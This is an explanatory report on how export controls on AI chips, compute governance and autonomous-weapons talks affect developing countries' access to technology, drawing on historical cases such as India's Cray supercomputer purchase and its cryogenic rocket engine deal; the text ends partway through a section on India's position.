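# Technology denial and the Global South: developing countries' positions on controls over AI weapons, chips and computing power

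## What is technology denial?

India's *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a three-page working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, lists twelve principles for any future rules. Most of them concern weapons and the law of war, but one reads, "Access to technology for peaceful and developmental applications must not be restricted." The worry is that rules against dangerous uses of artificial intelligence (AI) will also cut poorer countries off from its ordinary uses in farming, medicine and industry, a result known as technology denial.

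Technology denial means that one or more supplier states withhold a technology with civilian uses from another country. They may do this by law, by refusing a licence, or by pressuring the companies that make the goods. The term is neutral about the motive. Most people would support a state that keeps centrifuge parts from a government it suspects of building a nuclear bomb, but that is also technology denial.

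Disputes over technology denial are nearly always about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The category is old and broad. A July rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which runs most American export controls on such goods, mentions dual-use items that help with oil and gas production, desalination and civil nuclear power. An export control is a national rule that requires a licence before listed goods, software or know-how may go abroad. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it, attach conditions or delay a decision. *Silicon Borders*, in The Cairo Review, recounts how the Reagan administration debated for years in the 1980s whether India could buy a supercomputer, and then licensed a mid-powered Cray.

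"Global South" is the loosest of the terms. It covers the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and the Pacific, but there is no fixed list. The closest thing to a membership list is that of the Group of 77, a bargaining coalition at the United Nations that has grown to 134 states. China is hard to classify because the usual geographic lists include it, while the United States treats it as its chief rival. *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, by the Paraguayan digital-rights organisation TEDIC, describes the term, as speakers used it around India's 2026 AI summit, as "a position rather than a place" and as a label that outsiders apply to very different countries. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, divides developing states into types by their capabilities, with the small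 island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean as examples of one type.

These countries also want different things. In Geneva, Brazil, Mexico and Panama are among the seven countries that led the push for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in November 2026. India would let each state carry out any rules under its own national policies. Their access to chips differs too. Under the July BIS rule, the United Arab Emirates government and approved companies there get advanced American computing hardware without a licence. Four months later, Brazil was added to a list of countries that need one.

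### Why AI makes the problem harder

Software that finds objects in pictures can help a farmer's drone spot diseased plants, a hospital flag a shadow on an X-ray, or an army pick out vehicles. The neural network can have the same design in all three cases, and the same chips can train it, but the training pictures and the equipment connected to the software differ.

A government that wants to stop the military use of AI can regulate either that use or the ingredients of the technology (chips, models, software). If it regulates use, for instance by forbidding an army to let a system open fire on its own, farms and hospitals that use the same technology are unaffected. Rules on ingredients apply to everybody who needs them, so civilian buyers have to prove that their purchases are harmless. In its paper, India asks for rules on the "use and effects" of a weapon and none on its constituent technology.

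Regulators are drawn to controlling AI's ingredients because so few firms supply them. The Cairo Review puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI training chips at about 80 per cent, and identifies three points where the United States can restrict access: the chips, the large models, and the cloud services through which most people reach those models. Control is tightest over cloud services, because a company can cut off a customer's access to a remote model within hours, while no one can recall a chip once it has left. Open-weight models weaken this control somewhat, since anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them.

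The case for restriction also starts from the dual-use character of AI. An adversary with free access could use the same chips and models for intelligence analysis, logistics, weapons or cyberattacks, and inspecting a chip will not show which. Dual use therefore strengthens both the argument for controls and the complaint against them, so it cannot settle the dispute.

### Three causes of poor access

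Many countries have little access to advanced AI. Only some of that is denial, and three causes need keeping apart.

Deliberate denial is the clearest kind of technology denial. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep its lead, Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

Controls also affect countries they do not target. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed an American licence since 19 November 2026 to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS requires the licence because it sees a risk that the chips will be sent on to forbidden destinations, especially China.

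A country can lack computing power without any rule denying it access. Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 per cent of its data centres, and *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) names the cost of computing as a critical barrier. Electricity is often the more immediate problem. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, quotes the objection that the continent should not be discussing AI while it lacks basic electricity.

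The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A country facing deliberate denial can bargain or look for another supplier. If the lack of access is a side effect of export controls, the remedies are narrower drafting, exemptions, or better checks on where the chips end up. If the problem is a lack of money, electricity and skills, a university with four hours of electricity a day would be no better off even if Washington abolished every export control.

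In practice the causes compound one another. A licence application that takes a large cloud company's lawyer a week may be enough to deter a small firm in Jakarta, so this side effect does the most harm where resources are already short. Speakers in international debates seldom separate the causes, and some benefit from not doing so. A government that lacks the technology makes a more persuasive speech by saying that others are denying it access than by admitting that it has not built the electrical substations, while a supplier government finds it convenient to blame poverty for shortages that its own licensing office has caused.

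### Who decides

The argument runs through three settings, and developing states have a very different standing in each.

The weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols. Since 2017, its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems, which identify, select and engage a target without a human operator carrying out those steps. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a small developing state has the same power to block a text as a nuclear power. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia stopped a treaty mandate in November 2026, although by one campaign group's count 98 states supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating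 one. The parties instead gave the GGE two more years to write an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. India can therefore hold out for its sentence on peaceful access, but it cannot use the Geneva talks to stop a supplier state from writing its own export controls.

Developing states have no vote on chip export controls. The supplier's government decides, on grounds of its own national security. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the "AI Diffusion Rule", was meant to sort the world into three tiers for access to AI chips. It was an American agency's regulation, on which the public was invited to comment. The rule of November 2026 also had a comment period, of 60 days, and was written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to a BIS press statement (2026). Foreign governments can still complain, and complaints sometimes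 work. After protests from industry and from American partners and allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule formally rescinds most of it. Foreign governments can also strike a deal, as the Emirates did, though influence of this kind goes to countries that have something Washington wants.

Compute governance is the newest and least settled of the three. "Compute" is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute governance means regulating AI by controlling, monitoring or allocating compute. A typical proposal requires anyone who trains a model with more than a threshold amount of compute to report it or submit to tests. Export controls on chips are one version of the idea, but much of the interest in it comes from people concerned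 with AI safety rather than with any particular country. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that such thresholds become "a barrier to entry for local innovation" and leave the Global South renting its software and infrastructure from the North. That depends a good deal on how high the threshold is. A threshold far above what a developer in Nairobi could afford would not apply to that developer, though it may still determine which foreign models are available there.

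Parliaments, companies and small groups of mostly rich states each do part of compute governance. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries, all of them rich, were party to every one, while 118 were party to none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states. Participation has widened since the sample ended in mid-2024. India, for example, hosted the 2026 summit in the series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. *Governance Gaps* (2025), from the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, also found that most AI policy initiatives were in high-income countries, with growing activity in Latin America and South Asia.

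### Misuse and missed use

Which dangers get discussed depends partly on which countries take part. Rich countries with large AI industries worry mostly about misuse, such as weapons, disinformation, and systems that escape human control. Developing countries worry more about "missed use", as LaForge (2024) puts it in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, meaning the loss they suffer if AI could have improved their clinics, schools and harvests but never reached them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI uses the same phrase for benefits that people fail to take up or share because they do not trust the technology or their country lacks the capacity and institutions to use it.

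LaForge is also a co-author of the fullest statement of the argument, a 2024 brief for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency. It starts from an existing gap. Some 2.7 billion people, most of them in developing countries, have no internet access, and the International Monetary Fund estimates that raising internet penetration in sub-Saharan Africa by 10 per cent could add as much as 4 percentage points to income per head. The brief argues that missing out on AI would widen the same gap. It also argues that if fear of misuse dominates global rule-making, the rules will favour control and containment, which large incumbents can cope with but small newcomers cannot. Its example is a draft law in Kenya that would have required AI companies to obtain a costly licence before releasing a model. Kenyan start-ups protested that it would stifle them.

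Countries clearly lose out when they go without a useful technology, but the brief's examples don't show technology denial. The internet figures describe a shortage of cables, power and income, and Kenya's licence was a proposal by its own lawmakers. Neither is a case of one country withholding something from another. Technology denial requires a foreign rule or supplier that keeps the technology from a country, and the brief offers only a weak link of this kind, the habit of copying rich countries' regulations.

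Many developing countries hold both fears, and there is a dispute over whether the two compete. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that spending on safety helps emerging economies to innovate over the long run. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* notes that many African governments treat AI safety as a luxury that can wait until after basic development, but argues that disinformation, abusive surveillance and lost jobs have already reached the continent. The T20 Brasil brief concedes much of this. It cites São Paulo, which deployed American facial-recognition and predictive-policing tools despite concerns about racial discrimination, and holds that safety and innovation are compatible. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister,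 listed "fair access to compute and data" among the things that AI safety requires for India and the Global South.

### How to test a claim of denial

A claim of technology denial is about particular events, so one can check it by asking who refused what to whom, under which rule, and what the buyer would have had without the refusal.

Brazil's position since November 2026 shows how the questions apply. The rule and the goods, top-tier AI chips, are easy to identify, but the reason is less clear. Tang quotes the rule's general ground for listing all five countries, that they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complains that the text never explains why Brazil in particular is among them. There has been no refusal so far, because the rule only adds a licence requirement and BIS may well approve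 applications. Without the rule, Brazilian companies could have ordered the chips without asking permission, if they had the money and the power supply. The rule also exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the US, subject to reporting, so an American cloud company can still equip a data centre in Brazil and rent out the capacity, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for a licence. If the rule harms Brazil, it may do so more by limiting Brazilian ownership of the machines than by limiting their use.

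A university in a country with no data centre and an unreliable grid usually cannot point to a refusal or a rule that explains its lack of computing power. It would have the same computing power without the export controls.

The test can miss denials that leave no refusal on record. A buyer who expects a refusal may never apply, and a supplier may decline a sale that the law would have allowed; The Cairo Review notes that companies tend to over-comply with export restrictions. The lack of a recorded refusal is therefore only weak evidence that no denial took place, and it is weakest for a country that has the money and electricity to use the chips but still does not get them.

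## Did earlier arms controls block civilian technology?

Governments have restricted trade in nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology for about half a century, so claims of denial can be checked against past cases. Exporting governments publish totals of what they refuse but rarely describe individual cases. Importing countries keep citing a few cases and seldom count all their refusals. India's grievances are the best documented, and two of them, over a supercomputer and a rocket engine, are detailed enough to trace from order to outcome.

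### Treaties and supplier groups

A treaty on weapons of mass destruction legally binds its parties and is open to nearly every state. It usually pairs its ban with a peaceful-uses clause, under which the ban must not hamper civilian access. A supplier group is an informal club of exporting governments that agree on a list of sensitive goods and on guidelines for selling them. Each government then applies the list through its own licensing office. The United States stated that the groups "are not treaties" in the United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022), a collection of governments' views on access to civilian technology.

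| Technology | Treaty and access clause | Supplier group, founding year, members in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV | Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974, 48 |
| Chemical | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XI | Australia Group, 1985, 42 and the European Union |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention, Article X | Australia Group |
| Missiles | None | Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987, 35 |
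| Other dual-use goods | None | Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996, 42 |

Some proposals for AI now take the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a model. Under its Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention commits its parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by barring parties from keeping restrictions among themselves, even under other international agreements, that are incompatible with the convention and impede peaceful trade in chemicals.

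All three treaties also contain duties not to help others get the weapons. A government that blocks the sale of a fermenter can therefore cite one article, and the buyer can cite another. Germany told the United Nations that each party decides for itself whether a transfer is compatible with its obligations, which in practice means that the exporter judges its own refusals.

### The nuclear suppliers and India

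India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and described the test as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. Nuclear exporters concluded that buyers could use civilian exports to make bombs, and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

In *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a talk to Indian industrialists, Siddhartha (1996) described the next twenty years as a series of Indian advances and foreign reactions. India began building heavy-water plants with French and West German equipment, and in 1978 the suppliers added heavy-water equipment to their list. India expanded its reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, and by 1990 the suppliers had listed more reprocessing equipment. After reports that India could enrich uranium, the NSG extended its controls to dual-use goods in 1992. By 1993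 it also required "full-scope safeguards", meaning a buyer had to open all its nuclear sites to international inspectors, not only the one using the import. India could not qualify because it kept its weapons work closed to inspection.

Siddhartha writes as an advocate and blames a white North that fears a "Brown-Black South", though he concedes that Iraq's activities also prompted the last of these changes. His timeline is weak evidence that the lists held India back, because in most of these instances the suppliers acted after India had already taken the step. It does show that the controls reached ordinary industry. Around 1992, Indian machine-tool makers who wanted to import servomotors, ball screws and limit switches, all standard parts of a computer-controlled lathe, had to certify that no army, police force, nuclear plant or missile project would use them. However, he describes only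 paperwork and suspicion here, and gives no count of refused orders.

Article IV did not help India, because the right belongs to parties to the treaty and India has never joined. Countries inside the treaty complain instead that suppliers add conditions that are not in it. Egypt told the United Nations that it "categorically rejects" demands that a country accept an additional protocol, an agreement for wider inspections, before it can have nuclear cooperation. Egypt also complained that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has too little money to meet requests for technology transfer, a problem that would remain even if every supplier group dissolved.

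In September 2008 the NSG, at Washington's urging, exempted India from the full-scope rule. India had agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to place the civilian ones under IAEA inspection. In return, members could sell it reactors and uranium, even though it kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. The waiver may show that suppliers relax controls once a buyer answers their security concerns, but it is at least as good evidence that access depends on who the buyer is. Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons and is outside the treaty, has asked for similar treatment without getting it, though its record includes the black market in centrifuges that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to running. States that had given up nuclear weapons in exchange for Article IV saw India receive much the same trade without accepting that bargain.

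### What the licence figures show

The Australia Group was formed after ordinary trade had contributed to Iraq's chemical weapons programme. In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iran, and it emerged that foreign engineering firms, mostly unwitting, had been helping Iraq build its chemical industry. Australia put export controls on eight chemicals used to make such weapons, and fourteen other countries introduced controls of their own. Because their lists differed, Iraqi buyers and their front companies shopped around. In June 1985 the fifteen governments met to align the lists. Australia, which chairs the group, reports that Iraqi production then slowed.

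Australia also makes the strong claim that there is no evidence that the group or its sister regimes have ever caused the denial of an export for peaceful purposes. The best figures supporting this come from the European Union. In 2019 trade subject to EU controls exceeded €50 billion, or 2.2 per cent of all exports from the bloc. Licensing offices refused 603 exports, worth 0.02 per cent of all EU exports. That is a little under 1 per cent of controlled trade by value, or roughly €450 million. The United States reports that controls affect 1 per cent or less of world trade and that over the decades its officials have refused a single-digit percentage of licence applications.

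These figures show that the regimes do not block trade in general. They are weak evidence against a particular country's complaint, though, because they pool all destinations. An overall refusal rate of 1 per cent is compatible with a very high rate for a few countries. The figures cover all controlled goods, and neither the EU nor the United States gives a separate figure for chemical and biological items. They also omit buyers who never applied or who gave up waiting.

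Cuba told the United Nations that in 2020 the German companies Sartorius and Merck and the laboratory supplier Cytiva stopped shipping to it, and that it could not obtain 32 items of equipment and supplies for making and testing candidate COVID-19 vaccines. It put the total damage to its health sector at $198.3 million for April to December of that year. These are Cuba's own figures, but the items it listed, including filtration tanks, reagents and purification equipment, are specific and plainly civilian. Cuba blames the American embargo, which covers foreign products with more than 10 per cent American content, and not the Australia Group. The case doesn't contradict Australia's claim, but only because that claim concerns the export control groups and leaves out controls that a single powerful exporter imposes alone.

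Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are still arguing about Article X. A working group whose mandate ends in December 2026 has been drafting two linked mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one for cooperation and assistance. In August its members agreed a paragraph on transfer restrictions, but only after it was rewritten to recall what earlier conferences had accepted, and one sub-paragraph remained open, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Some delegates have begun to talk quietly about using a different forum. Richard Guthrie, the report's author, thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no equivalent of Article X and so would spare them the bargaining. Article X gives developing states leverage, but other states may respond by moving to another forum.

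### The Cray supercomputers

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. According to The Cairo Review, the Pentagon objected because India had an active nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, and because designers of bombs and missiles used the same kind of machine.

India and the United States argued over the conditions of the sale. The Americans at first wanted their own staff to operate the computer and the right to make surprise inspections. India regarded both demands as an infringement of its sovereignty. The Christian Science Monitor reported that by December 1986 Washington was widely believed to have dropped them, and that India had shown interest in a Japanese machine. In March 1987 President Reagan wrote to the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, that a safeguards package initialled in New Delhi was a satisfactory basis for the sale (National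 Security Archive, 1987).

India had asked for the Cray XMP-24, which had two processors, but in October 1987 it settled for the single-processor XMP-14 at $20 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, it was the first Third World country cleared to buy one. In the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a minister conceded to the upper house of India's parliament that Washington did not consider the larger machine "releasable", but said that the smaller one met India's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the larger one. The minister had reason to defend the purchase. Still, the United States had limited the computing capacity India could buy while allowing the export of the technology itself.

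The Cray went to a weather-forecasting centre in New Delhi, where it stayed under direct American security until 1994 (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*). *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites Indian press reports that the centre had turned away engineers who wanted the machine for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Cray's officials offered the story as proof that safeguards worked, but it is equally evidence that the military demand the Pentagon feared was real.

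A second sale fell through after Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials disagreed for two years over how to keep it away from weapons work, and India gave up in December 1992. Cray found no other buyer and used the computer to test spare parts. Auerbach describes delay and deadlock but no formal refusal, so a table of refused licences might well have missed the case.

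The objectors had reasons for singling out this customer. *Made in America?* (1998), a Washington Post article from the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns for tighter controls, calls the institute a key missile research site. An earlier Post article, reprinted by the same group, warned in 1990 that supercomputers could speed up India's work on long-range missiles with hydrogen bombs, and made similar arguments against sales to Brazil and Israel. On the other side, Siddhartha cites a 1990 report from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, which concluded that designing a nuclear weapon does not require a supercomputer. Both claims could be right, since a supercomputer can help improve a bomb that a country could have built without one.

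India meanwhile built its own supercomputer. The government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988 and gave it three years and 30 crore (300 million) rupees. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991 (Kuvelkar, *Supercomputing in India*, 2019). Its engineers could not buy one very fast processor, so they linked many slow ones, called transputers, which the British firm Inmos sold commercially. A PARAM cost about $350,000, and by early 1993 it had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. A Cray executive complained that Washington had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers.

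The Indian case is the favourite example of denial that backfired, but it is somewhat overstated. C-DAC traces its founding to the American denial, and Kuvelkar's slides state that the United States refused the sale but omit the XMP-14 that it licensed. Indian work on parallel computing began before the refusal, since the National Aerospace Laboratories in Bangalore had a project running by 1986. Raw speed was also a flattering measure of the PARAM. A former C-DAC engineer who had helped move a weather program from the Cray to three Indian machines, and had since joined Cray's parent company, reported that the PARAM's results were inexact and its performance unstable. C-DAC's director replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway.

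Indian buyers preferred American supercomputers once they had a choice. Washington markedly relaxed its computer controls for India in October 1995. A year later even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own parallel computer, was planning to buy a Cray. Its head of computing explained that Indian machines would need modification for some high-speed jobs. By 2019 India's three fastest computers were all Crays. The top two were used for weather and climate, and the third was at the Indian Institute of Science.

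Critics of the controls conclude that suppliers should not restrict what buyers can soon make or get elsewhere. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made a similar point in 1998. It cited a study finding that controls on computers below 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second, a forerunner of today's chip ratings) would become steadily less effective and would damage the credibility of controls in general. C-DAC had expected to reach 10,000 MTOPS by the end of 1995. Gary Milhollin, the director of the Wisconsin Project, drew the opposite lesson from PARAM, telling Auerbach that somebody's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle.

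### The cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen and gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical rockets do. A launcher with one in its top stage can lift heavy communications satellites towards geostationary orbit. In January 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy two such stages from Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency's commercial arm, with an option on three more. The price of 235 crore rupees, about $120 million, included the technology to make the stages in India. These terms are in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

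The obstacle was the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), whose members put rocket engines with a total impulse of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more in their most sensitive category. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time. This engine delivered 75,000 newtons, and the stage that India later built to the same specification fires for 720 seconds. That gives 54 million newton-seconds, about fifty times the limit, so the suppliers had a clear case under the text of the rule. The Week blames ISRO for signing anyway, and quotes S. Chandrashekhar, an official at ISRO headquarters, who had warned that sanctions were inevitable and that the crumbling Soviet Union would not withstand American pressure.

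The rule, however, is based on size and ignores whether an engine suits a missile. Liquid hydrogen boils away, so crews have to load it shortly before launch, and The Space Review notes that specialists consider cryogenic engines unusable in long-range missiles. The members' worry makes more sense in the context of the whole Indian programme. Siddhartha's timeline includes a 1990 public lecture in which A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, the head of India's missile effort, revealed links between the space agency and the defence laboratories.

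The MTCR's guidelines also include peaceful-uses language. They are not meant to impede national space programmes, as long as those programmes could not contribute to delivery systems for weapons of mass destruction. Almost any satellite launcher could contribute to such systems, so the exception covers nearly as much as the assurance does.

The United States imposed sanctions on ISRO and Glavkosmos on 11 May 1992. According to the U.S. State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), the sanctions barred both for two years from receiving American licensed exports, selling to the United States or holding US government contracts, and all the MTCR's members had judged the deal inconsistent with the guidelines. Washington then offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, access to the commercial launch market and a place in the International Space Station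 if it withdrew. In July 1993 Russia invoked force majeure and cancelled the transfer of technology. This is hard to reconcile with Australia's claim that the regimes have never blocked a peaceful export. Defenders of that claim would have to argue that a satellite launcher is not peaceful if someone might adapt it into a missile, and the MTCR guidelines come close to that position.

But Russia kept selling to India under a compromise between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin, which allowed it to supply engines but no know-how. India received seven complete stages, two more than the original contract had allowed for even with its option. *Import of Cryogenic Engines* (2010), an answer to the Lok Sabha, India's lower house of parliament, puts the total price at 400 crore rupees. FlightGlobal also reported plans for two mock-up engines for ground tests. Some know-how had already reached India.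 The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* noted that Indian scientists had told reporters they had received drawings of the engine. Russia also sold India special materials for the engine, and Glavkosmos helped to build the plant that fuels the stage at the launch site.

India still needed two decades to make the engine itself. ISRO's chairman predicted success by 1997, but his engineers admitted privately that it would take at least ten years, according to Frontline's *Russian route* (2014). ISRO approved the project in April 1994. The first engine caught fire on the test stand in February 2000, a later one passed its test in 2002, and a complete stage ran for the full flight time in November 2007. The first flight failed in April 2010 because a fuel pump malfunctioned. A rocket with an Indian cryogenic stage finally reached orbit on 5 January 2014, according to ISRO's *GSLV-D5/GSAT-14*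 (2014).

The sanctions denied technology to a civilian programme and probably delayed it by years, but nobody can say how much of the twenty-year delay they caused. Before the Russian contract, ISRO had tested a small cryogenic engine and planned a larger one on a simpler design. It dropped the larger one in favour of the Russian engine, kept to the Russian design after 1993 to save time, and then struggled with its complexity. Frontline doubts that going "via Moscow" was the best route, and ISRO returned to the simpler cycle for its next, more powerful engine. Having the Russian hardware did not guarantee success either, as four of the six launches that used it failed.

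### Where the restrictions came from

No government has published the share of refusals that rest on treaty law, and it would be hard to calculate because a national licensing office issues every refusal. Treaties played little part in the refusals described above. American licensing policy held up the Crays, and an American embargo cut off Cuba. The engine conflicted with the guideline of a supplier group in a field that has no treaty, and an American statute gave that guideline its force. The NPT does restrict trade directly, since parties may supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. But that duty covers the exported material, while the NSG extended the requirement to all of the buyer's nuclear material.

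Suppliers reply that the groups put treaty obligations into practice. Canada sees a "direct link" between the two and points to Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to run export controls that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. The resolution supports this argument only in part, because it lets each government choose which goods to list and which buyers to refuse. Many governments outside the groups have adopted the groups' lists.

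The history of Article XI is discouraging for states that want an access clause. Its drafters meant it to cover restrictions in other agreements too, yet the Australia Group has kept its control lists ever since. China wants export control groups to admit all eligible states and to explain new controls to the United Nations. Australia objects that members would stop sharing intelligence about front companies if the countries concerned were present, and that licensing officers with less information would refuse more licences. The objection is self-serving but plausible, because an official who cannot check a buyer has little reason to risk approving the sale.

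India's own solution was to join the supplier groups, entering the MTCR in 2016 and the Australia Group in 2018. It now applies the lists that Siddhartha had described to Indian industrialists as the work of "technology cartels". That option is open to countries whose export industries make them worth recruiting. For other countries, the 1995 CCW protocol banning blinding laser weapons may be a more encouraging precedent, because the states that agreed it did not set up a supplier group alongside it.

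## What have developing states said in the autonomous weapons talks?

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. They held three informal expert meetings and then, at a review conference in 2016, set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At its first session, the group agreed conclusions that included a sentence protecting civilian access to the technology, and India still insists on such a sentence. But many developing states, including several that complain of technology denial in other forums, want a binding treaty on these weapons.

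### How the CCW takes decisions

The convention has five protocols, on matters such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A sixth would bind only the states that chose to join it, but any party to the convention could block it under the consensus rule.

The consensus rule also governs procedure. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, reports that some states have prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, keeping observers out and insisting that sessions stay informal. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes. Human Rights Watch (2022) judged the CCW unlikely to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons because of the consensus rule, the parties' lack of common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. The convention's record supports this judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty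 Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, the CCW had last produced a new law on a weapon 30 years earlier. The parties agreed a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

A veto is much more useful for keeping something out of a text than for getting a new treaty, because each of the 127 other parties also has one.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, notes in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that under Article 8 of the convention a majority of the parties, now 65 or more, can have a negotiating conference called. That would start talks despite Russian or American objections. But the conference would still have to agree on a text, and the same states would probably insist on consensus there too.

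### How civilian access became guiding principle (j)

Reports of CCW meetings seldom name the country behind an opinion, so it is hard to attribute the access argument to any one state. India came close to making it at the first informal meeting in May 2014, when its delegation said that controls should not widen the technology gap between states. But the remark concerned armed conflict, and India seems to have been more worried then about unequal armies than about access to civilian technology such as farm drones or hospital scanners.

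The civilian version appeared in an agreed text in November 2017, at the end of the GGE's first session. The group acknowledged the technology's dual nature and concluded that its work should not hamper progress in, or access to, civilian research, development and use. The Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the session. Chairs propose wording for others to amend, so Gill may have helped write the sentence, but every delegation present had to accept it.

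Russia also argued for protecting access to the technology, saying in a working paper for the same session that civilian and military work on autonomy is hard to tell apart and that the talks should not deprive people of the technology's benefits. From the beginning, developing states backed this argument because they feared losing a useful technology, while Russia, which was already resisting new rules on the weapons, treated it as a reason to regulate nothing.

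In August 2018, again under Gill, the group drew up ten "possible guiding principles". One was that discussions and any potential policy measures within the CCW should not "hamper progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent ...". "Peaceful uses" replaced a longer phrase about civilian research in the 2017 version, which brought the wording closer to that of the nuclear treaty. The principle also now covered any measure the CCW might take, not only the group's own efforts. In 2019 the group inserted a new principle on the interaction between humans and machines, which moved the access principle from (i) to (j). The parties to the convention endorsed all eleven that November.

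Principle (j) is much weaker than the access clauses in the chemical and biological weapons treaties. It is a political statement that uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". It does not define hampering or name anyone to decide whether it has occurred. It also applies only to measures taken in the CCW, so it does not cover export controls.

Delegates do not seem to have spent much time on technology denial. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) has one sentence on the subject, in which unnamed speakers note the technology's dual-use character and the importance of not hindering civilian development. The rest of the summary is mostly about the law of war, human control and the form of a possible agreement.

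Another passage in the summary matters more for civilian users. Many delegations preferred a "technology-neutral approach" that focuses on the human role in the use of force, and thought this more fruitful than detailed talks about technical characteristics. Such a rule might limit how long a weapon may search for targets unsupervised, or require that an operator can call it off. It would not apply to a company that makes crop-spraying drones. These delegations mainly wanted to keep humans responsible for killing, but their approach also gives India most of what it seeks with its sentence on access.

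### India, China and the case against regulating technology

India set out its reasoning most fully in its 2025 working paper, which starts from the claim that technology is "value-neutral", neither good nor bad and neither legal nor illegal in itself, and that states should not stigmatise it for fear of misuse. India bases on this claim both its view that rules should cover only a weapon's use and effects and its sentence on access. The sentence on access follows fairly naturally, because if an image-recognition model is not suspect in itself, there is no obvious reason to keep it from anybody.

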